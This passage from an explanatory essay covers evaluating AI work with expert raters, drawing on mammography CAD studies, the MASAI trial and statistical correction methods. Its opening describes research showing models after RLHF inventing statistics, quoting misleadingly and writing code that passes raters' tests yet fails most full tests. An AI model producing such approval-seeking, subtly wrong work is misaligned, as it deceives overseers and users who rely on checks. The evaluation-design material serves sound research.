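A rater who could not have done the work can still find some of its flaws. In Wen and colleagues' study, the people judging answers easily caught a model that began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. The programmers caught code that failed the first test they tried, and code that would read past the end of a list, a common mistake they knew to look for. Raters also tend to agree about flaws that are visible on the page. In Hosking and colleagues' study, agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

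After RLHF, raters missed other kinds of flaws. The model invented statistics that fitted its argument, or quoted parts of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its arguments became consistent but contained subtle mistakes about cause and effect. In one pair of incorrect programs, the one written after RLHF passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The one written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, but its errors were easier to catch.

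People were capable of finding most of these flaws. Without a time limit, people had established the right answers to the questions and written the full sets of tests. A rater with the passage and an hour could have found that a quotation was invented. More time would not help a rater who lacks the knowledge to recognise a false premise or to tell that a much better solution exists. Such a rater can still check whether the parts of an answer contradict each other, whether its sources exist and whether a program runs, but passing these checks doesn't show that the work is right.

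Unreadable work deserves suspicion for the same reason. After RLHF, incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts, so raters stopped trying to follow them and relied on tests that the programs passed. Chandna and colleagues point out that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code, so training for approval may not have been the cause. Either way, a maintainer who rejects such code may be right that nobody could find a bug by reading it, even if the maintainer can't name one.

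## Checking radiologists' judgments against patient outcomes

Radiologists who read mammograms can often learn whether they were right, whereas a maintainer who rejects a tangled change may never learn whether it would have caused trouble. Some women with apparently clear results are diagnosed with cancer within a year or two, and cancer registries record those diagnoses. Researchers have used these records to check both the computer-aided detection software that American clinics adopted in the 2000s and today's AI.

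### Counting right and wrong answers

In breast screening, radiologists read the mammograms of women without symptoms and recall women for further tests if their images look suspicious. The table shows invented results for 10,000 women.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 40 | 995 | 1,035 |
| Given a clear result | 10 | 8,955 | 8,965 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

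Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologists recalled, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, here 90%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity is H and specificity is 100% minus F. The recall rate is the share of all women recalled, about 10%.

The ten women with cancer and a clear result have interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Radiologists may not have missed all ten, since a tumour can grow after the mammogram. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that screening programmes can't avoid every interval cancer but treat their rate as a key sign of quality, partly because these cancers tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening.

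Because so few women have cancer, a small change in specificity affects many more people than the same change in sensitivity. Among these 10,000 women, a one-percentage-point drop in specificity would cause about 100 more false alarms, while a one-point rise in sensitivity would lead to an average of 0.5 more cancers being found.

### Software that marked too much

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, after promising studies on collections of test images. The software marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decided whether any mattered. Most marks were false. Radiology Today put the rate at one false mark for every two images, or two for a typical four-image mammogram. If a radiologist working alone misses one cancer in every 1,000 women, finding it with CAD means dismissing about 2,000 false marks. The magazine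 added that experienced radiologists often viewed CAD "with suspicion".

Clinics adopted CAD anyway, helped by insurers' payments. Radiologists used it on less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Medicare later paid about $7 a mammogram for CAD and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year.

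In the United States, one radiologist usually read each mammogram. CAD added output for that radiologist to review, and the clinic could bill extra for it. CAD did not threaten radiologists' jobs in the way that stocking frames or machine translation threatened other workers. They therefore had a financial reason to favour it, which makes their complaints about it more convincing than usual.

*Radiologists' Perceptions of Computer Aided Detection Versus Double Reading for Mammography Interpretation* reports a postal survey of 257 radiologists' opinions of computer-aided detection and of having a second radiologist read the same images.

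| Share of radiologists who agreed that it | CAD | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Increases the recall rate | 65% | 50% |
| Improves the cancer detection rate | 55% | 74% |
| Improves the profitability of breast imaging | 44% | 2% |
| Takes too much time | 16% | 71% |

The survey's abstract wrongly reports that radiologists said CAD decreased recalls. The questionnaire, *Survey of Mammography Practice*, asked whether CAD "increases recall rate". It also asked how many mammograms the radiologists had read in 2005 and whether they would have fast internet by 2007, so they probably answered before the first large study of CAD's effect on patients appeared in April 2007. Their answers can therefore serve as predictions.

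Radiologists with specialist training in breast imaging were less enthusiastic about CAD. The researchers classed 42% of them as neutral or unfavourable, compared with 18% of the others. Only 21 of the 257 radiologists had this training, so the difference is suggestive at best.

### What happened to the patients

For the 2007 study, Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. They used cancer registries to find the 2,351 women diagnosed within a year of screening. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during the study, so the researchers could compare results there before and after.

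Constance Lehman and colleagues published a larger study in 2015, using 625,625 digital mammograms taken from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. The 271 radiologists who read the mammograms used CAD for about four-fifths of them. Lehman's team compared readings with and without CAD, adjusting for differences such as the women's ages.

| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
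|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0%, possibly by chance | 87.3% | 85.3%, possibly by chance |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6%, possibly by chance |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7%, possibly by chance |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20, possibly by chance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | Not reported | Not reported |

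In Fenton's study, CAD seems mainly to have made radiologists quicker to call a mammogram suspicious. Calculated from the raw figures at the seven facilities, d', which measures how well radiologists distinguish mammograms with cancer from those without, was about 2.1 both before and after CAD was introduced. Over the same period c, which measures how much evidence radiologists needed to recall a woman, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. After adjusting for differences between facilities, patients and radiologists, Fenton's team concluded that overall accuracy had also fallen. They estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found.

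Many radiologists defended CAD. *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) collected their reactions. Stamatia Destounis, who worked at a breast clinic, objected that the radiologists using CAD were less experienced and still learning to use it. Fenton replied that the facilities had used it for an average of 18 months, that leaving out the first three months changed the results little, and that the effect showed no sign of fading. An executive at Hologic, which owned the maker of the software, objected that patients differed between facilities with and without CAD. This was a fair criticism of comparisons between facilities, but it did not explain why recalls rose at the same seven facilities after they installed CAD.

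Another executive, from a chain of breast clinics, said every physician he had spoken to had a case or two in which CAD had marked a cancer they would have missed. These stories are no better as evidence than an interpreter's list of machine translation disasters, because a radiologist remembers a cancer that the software marked but has no similar memory of one that both missed.

Carl D'Orsi, one of the study's authors, blamed the loss of accuracy on the false marks. His opinion deserves particular weight because he owned shares in the company that made the software and was paid to advise it. He recommended that radiologists read the whole mammogram before looking at the marks, and that they not dismiss a suspicious area because CAD hadn't marked it.

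His advice fits a result in Lehman's study. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. They may have missed cancers that the software didn't mark, as readers did in experiments where the AI's suggestions were wrong. Lehman's team urged caution about this result because it came from a subgroup.

### Which complaints the outcomes supported

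The complaint about false alarms was right for the early years. In Fenton's first study, the recall rate rose by about three percentage points with CAD. In his follow-up study of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006, as summarised by NEJM Clinician, it rose by only half a point, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In Lehman's later study, which covered only digital mammograms, the rate was no higher with CAD. The software may have improved, or radiologists may have learned to ignore most of its marks.

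Patient outcomes gave much less support to the 55% of surveyed radiologists who believed that CAD improved cancer detection. Neither Fenton's first study nor Lehman's found a reliable increase in cancers detected. Lehman's study found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, at 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without it. Detection of invasive cancer did not improve.

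Radiologists had a good opportunity to notice CAD's false alarms but almost none to notice a change in cancer detection. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year with CAD sees about 4,000 false marks and, at the rates in Fenton's study, recalls about 60 more women than before. About 11 of the 2,000 women have cancer. If CAD raised sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0%, the radiologist would detect one more cancer every two and a half years, and might never learn that CAD had made the difference.

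The practitioners' complaint about what they saw every day was therefore more reliable than their praise for a benefit they could not observe. Their praise also matched their financial interest, although we can't tell from the survey whether the money influenced them.

The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015) adapted a commentary Fenton wrote in response to Lehman's results. Radiologists still disagreed. In *Computer-Aided Detection May Not Improve Breast Cancer Screening*, Emily Conant, head of breast imaging at the University of Pennsylvania's medical centre, pointed out that developers had designed CAD for film and only later adapted it to digital images. That could explain its poor performance, but insurers were paying for the software as it was.

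### A randomised trial of AI in Sweden

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial, provides better evidence about current AI because it assigned women at random. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For half of the women in MASAI, an AI system first gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each mammogram scored 9 or below, and two read each one scored 10.

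In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report the final results on the trial's main question, whether the AI-supported method would lead to more interval cancers. They followed 105,915 women, who joined between April 2021 and December 2022, for up to two years after screening. The numbers of readings and of cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis, which an expert panel summarises in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

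| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55, possibly by chance | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' readings | 44% fewer | |

Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers with no increase in false alarms. In the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, though a reader who remembers CAD might have expected many more unnecessary tests. At that stage the groups' detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that could still have been due to chance, so even a trial of 80,000 women can be too small to settle whether a tool finds more cancers.

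The result for interval cancers is less impressive than some headlines suggested. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduces breast cancer diagnoses by 12% in the years after screening. The 12% is the difference between 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases compared with 93. The margin of error runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

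Gommers and colleagues decided beforehand that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in missed cancers, and it passed narrowly. A hospital manager can therefore correctly say that replacing many second readings did not cause a large increase, though a radiologist would also be right that the trial did not prove a reduction.

Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75, compared with 89), and fewer had grown beyond two centimetres or spread locally (38, compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues report these differences descriptively, and the numbers are too small for firm conclusions.

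### Results from ordinary screening

Germany's screening programme has tested AI on more women, but without assigning them at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, published in 2025, covers 463,094 women and 119 radiologists, who could choose whether to use the AI system. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. They recalled slightly fewer women when using AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without.

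Because radiologists chose when to use the software, the mammograms they read with it may have differed from the others in ways that adjustment did not remove. The German study also had no results for interval cancers. But like MASAI, it found more cancers without more recalls, and it did so in another country with a different AI system.

The expert panel also describes another non-randomised study, in which cancer detection rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and reading workload fell by 34%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, warns that before-and-after comparisons of programmes that adopt AI show larger gains than the randomised evidence does, and should be treated with more caution.

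### Objections that remain

Radiologists' organisations are open to AI for screening. In November 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomed the next phase of EDITH, an English trial, but warned that AI would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million.

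The College has a stake in the number of radiologists, but its warning is plausible. MASAI shows that AI can cut readings of screening mammograms by 44%, but the need for radiologists would fall by less. They also perform biopsies and read scans of patients with symptoms, and a method that finds more cancers creates more of this other work. The trial in England will take three years, so its results will come too late to help shorten this year's queues.

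Overdiagnosis is a harder problem. It means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, who is then treated unnecessarily. The European panel argues that most of the extra cancers in MASAI were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. This is somewhat reassuring because critics of CAD worried mostly about DCIS, but a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to ever cause symptoms.

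Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, the reduction would be about 0.6. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening or later, perhaps when they were harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers in later rounds, but if it mainly finds harmless ones, the gap in total cancers between the groups will never close.

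Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity. In MASAI, sensitivity was the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, so detecting a harmless cancer raised it. If AI had found the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from about 74% to 78%.

Radiologists can also reasonably ask whether the result holds outside Sweden. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, which largely answers an objection about dense breasts there. But *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found only one randomised trial that had demonstrated higher detection, in one country and with one AI system. When it pooled studies of AI systems working alone, it found that on average a system gave a mammogram with cancer a higher score than one without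 about 89% of the time. In a new programme, this figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. The review recommends a randomised trial in a second health system and studies covering different ethnic groups.

MASAI did not test whether radiologists lose skill when they use AI. It measured radiologists working with the software, so a radiologist who had become worse at reading alone could still have done well. The loss would appear only when the software failed, or when a cancer looked unlike anything in its training data. A hospital could check for it by turning the AI off for a small random share of readings every year and comparing the results. A trial that recruited for 20 months also could not show how well radiologists will read if they use AI from their first day of training.

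### One generation's failure and the next

AI did not fail in Sweden, although Fenton and Lehman's studies alone might have suggested that it would. The results differed partly because the software was different, but also because clinics used it differently.

Comparing the American studies with MASAI can't show how much better the new software is, because the studies also differed in other ways that could each affect the result. American clinics added CAD to a single radiologist's reading. MASAI used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist, and compared the result with readings by two radiologists. Swedish radiologists also recall about 2% of women, while those in Fenton's study recalled 10% even before CAD.

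Even the old software did better in a role more like this one. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, reviewed a British trial that compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists. One radiologist with CAD detected 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two radiologists detected 7.06, but the radiologist with CAD recalled more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%). A complaint about software should therefore specify the version and what people use it for.

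Versions of the same product can also differ. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of the AI system used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which had escaped radiologists at screening, the share stayed at about 45%. A hospital that buys the newer version therefore can't assume it will reduce interval cancers any more than the old one did.

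CAD's failure does justify demanding evidence from clinical practice, because the software won approval on the strength of test images and then disappointed in clinics. Modern AI shows a similar pattern. According to *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, AI did better than radiologists in studies where they read selected sets of images for research, but about as well as radiologists when compared with their original readings from ordinary screening. A radiologist who doubts a vendor's test results because of CAD therefore has good reason to ask for a trial, but CAD's history doesn't justify ignoring the trial's results.

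Many radiologists predicted that CAD would cause more false alarms, and at first they were right, so a hospital should take them seriously if they report that a new tool marks too much. The hospital should give less weight to their opinion, favorable or not, of whether the tool finds more cancers.

### When outcomes mislead

By the time a study of patient outcomes is published, the tool may have changed. Fenton's mammograms were between five and nine years old when he published. When his follow-up study appeared in 2011, a consultant told AuntMinnie, in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, that newer software made fewer false marks. Companies can make this reply to any study that takes years, and it is sometimes true. A hospital can respond by asking for evidence that the new version does better.

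Deaths are the most important outcome, but they take the longest to measure. In an editorial on Fenton's first study, the radiologist Ferris Hall called for trials that measured deaths, but expected new technology to make those trials obsolete. Proving that mammography itself saved lives had taken two to three decades of controversy. Researchers therefore count interval cancers instead, which takes about two years. This is a reasonable substitute because a missed cancer has more time to grow, but fewer interval cancers do not guarantee fewer deaths.

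A short follow-up can also make a wrong reading look right. Lehman's team followed each woman for 12 months or until her next screening mammogram, whichever came first. If a radiologist missed a small cancer and found it at the next routine screening, the earlier clear result counted as correct.

Cancers are rare enough that even large studies can be inconclusive. Fenton's 2007 study covered more than 400,000 mammograms, but only 156 of the women with cancer had been screened with CAD, so the true sensitivity with CAD could have been from 77% to 89%. Fenton's team estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, to measure CAD's effect properly. A single hospital that finds "no difference" after a year has learned almost nothing about missed cancers, though it may have learned a good deal about false alarms.

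People may also agree on an outcome and disagree about whether it is good. In Fenton's study, clinics found more DCIS after adopting CAD, though the increase may have been due to chance. The radiologist Stephen Feig told Ridley that most DCIS found by mammography would become invasive, so finding more was a benefit. Fenton replied that many such tumours might grow too slowly ever to be diagnosed otherwise, or that ordinary mammograms would find them in time. Counting more of the cancers found at screening can't resolve this disagreement.

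Records that cover only the women whom radiologists recalled are the most misleading. Suppose the clinic in the table at the start of this section recalls 1,035 women and finds 40 cancers, while another clinic with the same kind of patients recalls 300 and finds 30. The first clinic finds cancer in 4% of the women it recalls, and the second in 10%. If nobody follows up the women with clear results, the second clinic looks much more accurate, although it misses twice as many cancers. It also gives 725 fewer women a false alarm, so it may still be making the better choice. But its managers can't judge that without knowing about the missed cancers.

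The records have the same gap when a radiologist dismisses an AI system's mark. The woman gets a clear result and no biopsy, and unless she later falls ill, the radiologist's decision seems correct. Likewise, an employer who checks only the translations a reviewer flagged will find the reviewer's false alarms but none of the errors the reviewer let through.

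## How to run an expert evaluation that allows for both errors

Expert raters reject some sound work and pass some flawed work. An evaluator who re-examines only the rejected pieces will find the wrong rejections and conclude that the machine is better than it seemed, while re-examining only the accepted pieces leads to the opposite conclusion. Measuring both errors takes planning, but statisticians worked out the main methods decades ago.

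### Seven steps

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a machine translates patient leaflets well enough to publish. It could take these steps in order.

| Step | What it corrects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the standard and whose needs it serves | Raters applying different rules | Time, and probably an argument |
| 2. Choose raters with different stakes | A bias that one group shares | Some raters may know the work less well |
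| 3. Hide the source, then ask raters to guess it | Label effects and most effects of a stake | Raters can't look where machines usually fail |
| 4. Mix in seeded sound and flawed items | Unknown strictness and discrimination | Paid time spent on work of known quality |
| 5. Have raters mark each defect and explain it | Objections that nobody can check | Slower rating, and little credit for faults spread thinly |
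| 6. Have someone else settle disputed defects | Individual raters' mistakes | Another expert's time |
| 7. Compare the verdicts with outcomes | Mistakes that all the experts make | Months or years of waiting |

Evaluators should judge a leaflet by what patients need, because patients will act on it. A leaflet should fail for a wrong dosage but not for a stiff phrase. An employer may need a different standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for its own employees, though a buyer with a lower standard might still be satisfied.

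The hospital could hire working translators, retired translators and bilingual nurses as raters. If the working translators are stricter than the others on every kind of item, their training may be the cause, but if they are stricter only on the machine's items, they may have recognised which items were the machine's.

The hospital should also check whether the result depends on one person. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) compares key steps in chemical syntheses planned by an AI system with steps from the published literature. Ten experts rated the steps on four qualities, including feasibility and elegance. On each quality, at least one expert's ratings pointed the opposite way from the pooled result. The researchers then recalculated the results leaving out each expert in turn, and found that no result depended much on any one of them. This check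 takes almost no extra work, though it can't reveal a bias that all the experts share.

Removing a model's name does not always hide the source. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the files that raters saw but did not change the writing style. They acknowledge that raters may still have recognised some models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

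After raters have given their verdicts, an evaluator can ask them whether a person or a machine produced each piece and how they could tell. If half the pieces are a machine's and raters guess right about half the time, the source was probably hidden. A higher rate is harder to interpret. A rater might have recognised the machine's punctuation, which would let prejudice affect the verdict, or might have noticed a mistake that only machines make, which is part of judging quality. To find out whether style alone lowers the machine's ratings, the evaluator could give some good human translations the machine's punctuation habits and see whether raters reject them more often.

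Good seeded items take work to produce. The sound ones could be leaflets, some of them machine-translated, that two translators have independently checked against the originals. For the flawed ones, the hospital could copy a method from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers also checked that an AI reviewer missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

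Some seeded flaws will turn out to be unusable. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered 34 of an AI system's scores for teaching videos to see whether experts would notice. They later discarded eight, keeping only errors that an expert could verify from the video and on which expert opinion was clear.

If half the items are flawed, raters will probably flag more items than they would in daily work, as the radiologists did in the laboratory. The comparison within the test is still valid, because the raters judge the seeded items and the machine's items in the same frame of mind. But the hospital should not assume its staff would catch the same share of flaws in daily work.

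Raters should mark defects and also give a simple verdict of accept or reject. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts who scored business ideas often agreed on exact scores no more than they would by chance, but agreed more on which ideas belonged in the stronger half.

The person who settles disputes should see the leaflet and the alleged defect, but not who raised it or who translated the leaflet. That person should also check some leaflets that every rater accepted, because a flaw that every rater missed would not be disputed. For an early outcome measure, the hospital could ask patients, after they have read a leaflet, when and how they would take the medicine.

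### Correcting the acceptance rate

Suppose the raters accept 60% of the machine's leaflets, 75% of the seeded sound ones and 20% of the seeded flawed ones. If s is the share of the machine's leaflets that are sound, the acceptances should add up like this:

0.60 = 0.75 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s)

Solving for s gives the estimate:

s = (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.75 − 0.20) = 0.73

Out of 1,000 leaflets, about 727 would then be sound and 273 flawed. The raters would accept 545 of the sound ones and 55 of the flawed ones, which makes 600.

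Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is sometimes wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI models that grade other models' answers.

Dividing 0.60 by 0.75 gives 80%, which is right only if the raters never accept a flawed leaflet. METR adjusted for its maintainers' strictness in this simpler way.

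The next table keeps the other two acceptance rates at 60% and 75%.

| Flawed leaflets that raters accept | Estimated share of sound leaflets |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 73% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 57% |

The estimate also has a margin of error. If the raters judged 400 of the machine's leaflets and 100 seeded leaflets of each kind, the true share could plausibly be from 58% to 87%. More than half of this uncertainty comes from the sound seeded leaflets, because most of the machine's leaflets are sound and the estimate depends heavily on how often raters accept sound leaflets. A hospital that can seed only 200 leaflets should therefore make roughly 150 of them sound. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to choose the mix as results come in, which narrows the margin of error.

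### When the correction goes wrong

The seeded flaws may be easier to spot than the machine's own. If raters accept 20% of the leaflets with seeded flaws but 40% of those with the machine's own flaws, the hospital will estimate that 73% of the machine's leaflets are sound when only 57% are. Seeded flaws can also be harder to spot. In McAleese and colleagues' study, people found the inserted bugs harder to find than the natural ones. But a person had already caught the natural bugs, so they were probably easier to find than the average bug in ChatGPT's code.

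Raters who can barely tell sound leaflets from flawed ones are no use, however many seeds there are. Suppose they accept 50% of sound leaflets and 40% of flawed ones. If they accept 45% of the machine's leaflets, the formula gives a sound share of 50%. If they accept just two more leaflets in every hundred, the estimate rises to 70%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two acceptance rates, so halving the gap doubles the margin of error.

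Comparing two models with one set of seeded items can be misleading, according to the same paper. Suppose each model gets 70% of leaflets right, but one writes more smoothly, so raters accept 40% of its flawed leaflets and only 20% of the other's. Raters then accept 64.5% of the smoother model's leaflets and 58.5% of the other model's. If the hospital uses the 20% figure to correct both acceptance rates, it will estimate that the smoother model gets 81% right and the other 70%. Each model needs seeded flaws that resemble its own mistakes, which adds to the cost of every comparison.

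If the raters accept 80% of the machine's leaflets, the formula gives 109%, which is impossible. Chance could explain a small excess over 100%, but a large one suggests that the seeded sound leaflets looked worse to the raters than the machine's did.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers, using a patient's medical record as its example. The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority verdict, and counts how often each rater departs from it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

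An evaluator can estimate how accurate each expert is from how often the experts agree. Suppose three translators each judge the same large set of leaflets, half of them flawed. Ana and Ben agree on 58% of the leaflets, Ana and Cleo on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 52%. If their errors are independent and each translator is as accurate on sound leaflets as on flawed ones, the only reasonable set of accuracies that fits is 90% for Ana and 60% each for Ben and Cleo.

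The weights can overturn a majority. If Ana accepts a leaflet and the other two reject it, Ana's verdict multiplies the odds that it is sound by 9 (90/10), and each rejection multiplies them by two-thirds (40/60). If the odds were even to begin with, the leaflet now has an 80% chance of being sound.

The same agreement rates would arise if Ana were right 10% of the time and the others 40%. The verdicts alone can't rule this out, so the method has to assume that raters are right more often than not. That assumption fails for any flaw that most of them overlook. Suppose nine raters read only the English and pass a fluent leaflet that is missing a "not", while a tenth compares it with the original and rejects it. If this keeps happening, the method will score the tenth rater as inaccurate and give that person's verdicts less weight.

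A shared motive causes the same problem. If every translator marks down work that looks like a machine's, their agreement will make them all seem accurate. Weighting helps with errors that differ from rater to rater, but only evidence from outside the group, such as seeded items or outcomes, can expose an error that all of them make.

### Rewarding honest opinions

Some questions have no answer that anyone can check, such as whether a translated novel has kept its author's humour. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward honest answers to such questions. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

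score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose 40% of a group of literary translators say the humour survived and the rest say it was lost. Those who say it survived each predict that 35% of the group will agree, while the others each predict 20%. The average prediction is 25%, so "survived" scores ln(40/25), or 0.47. "Lost" scores −0.20, because 60% gave that answer but the average prediction was 74%. "Survived" scores higher, although fewer translators chose it, because it was more common than the group predicted. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

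The scoring rewards honest answers because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A translator who found the book funny expects more people to agree than the group as a whole predicts, and so expects a better score for saying it was funny.

This reasoning holds only for a large group whose members start from similar beliefs about how opinions vary and expect each other to answer honestly. They must also care more about their score than about how their answers are used. That is doubtful when jobs are at stake, since a $50 bonus won't persuade many translators to praise a machine that may cost them their income. A group could also agree in advance to answer "lost" and to predict that everyone will. Each member would score zero on that part, and the scores would not reveal the agreement.

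Even when it works, the method rewards sincere answers whether or not they are correct. A translator who sincerely but wrongly believes that machines cannot be funny will score well if the belief is more common than people expect. An evaluator could use the method for matters of taste, after removing as much of the raters' stake in the result as possible, but seeded items are better wherever someone can establish the right answer.

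### GDPval and its critics' hour

OpenAI's GDPval follows several of the seven steps. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real work into 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and people and explained their rankings. In the 2025 results, they judged the best model's work (Claude Opus 4.1) to be as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

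Comparing two pieces of work side by side largely removes the effect of strictness, because a harsh rater is harsh on both, but it does not correct for raters' difficulty in telling which piece is better. Two raters agreed 71% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. If one piece is always better and raters err independently, this means each rater picks the better piece about 82% of the time. A model whose work is really better in 20% of tasks would then win 31% of its comparisons. Rater errors therefore pull every model's win rate towards 50%, which looks like parity with professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues found more agreement on weaker models, so the distortion is probably smaller for those.

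They also had other professionals re-rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's. In about 23% of these second ratings, the professionals preferred GPT-5's work. In around half, they judged it acceptable but weaker, and in about 29% they judged it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. These ratings are useful because a win rate alone counts a dull report and a dangerous diagnosis as the same loss. But re-rating only the losses can only raise GPT-5's win rate. Some of its wins would presumably have become losses if other professionals had re-rated those too.

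GDPval's procedure uses no seeded items, so it can't measure how often professionals overlook a serious error. It also took roughly 2,000 hours of professional time per model, because each model had nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks and a comparison took over an hour on average.

OpenAI therefore built an AI grader, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. Agreement was lower on work by the more capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models favour their own work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study that uses GDPval's tasks, replaces the professionals with a Google model that is not told which work is the machine's. Three AI graders from different companies agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time. This suggests that AI grading is fairly consistent, but the three models could share preferences that accountants or nurses do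 not.

### Criteria that physicians write in advance

Raters in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, answer a narrower question, which is whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test for Chinese medicine, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. A typical conversation has 11 criteria, and an AI model does the checking.

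*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They passed 77% of the answers overall, and two physicians passing answers at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time.

Very little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians cut the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Yes-or-no questions about specific criteria may give evaluators less room to apply their own rules than the psychiatrists' five-point scale did.

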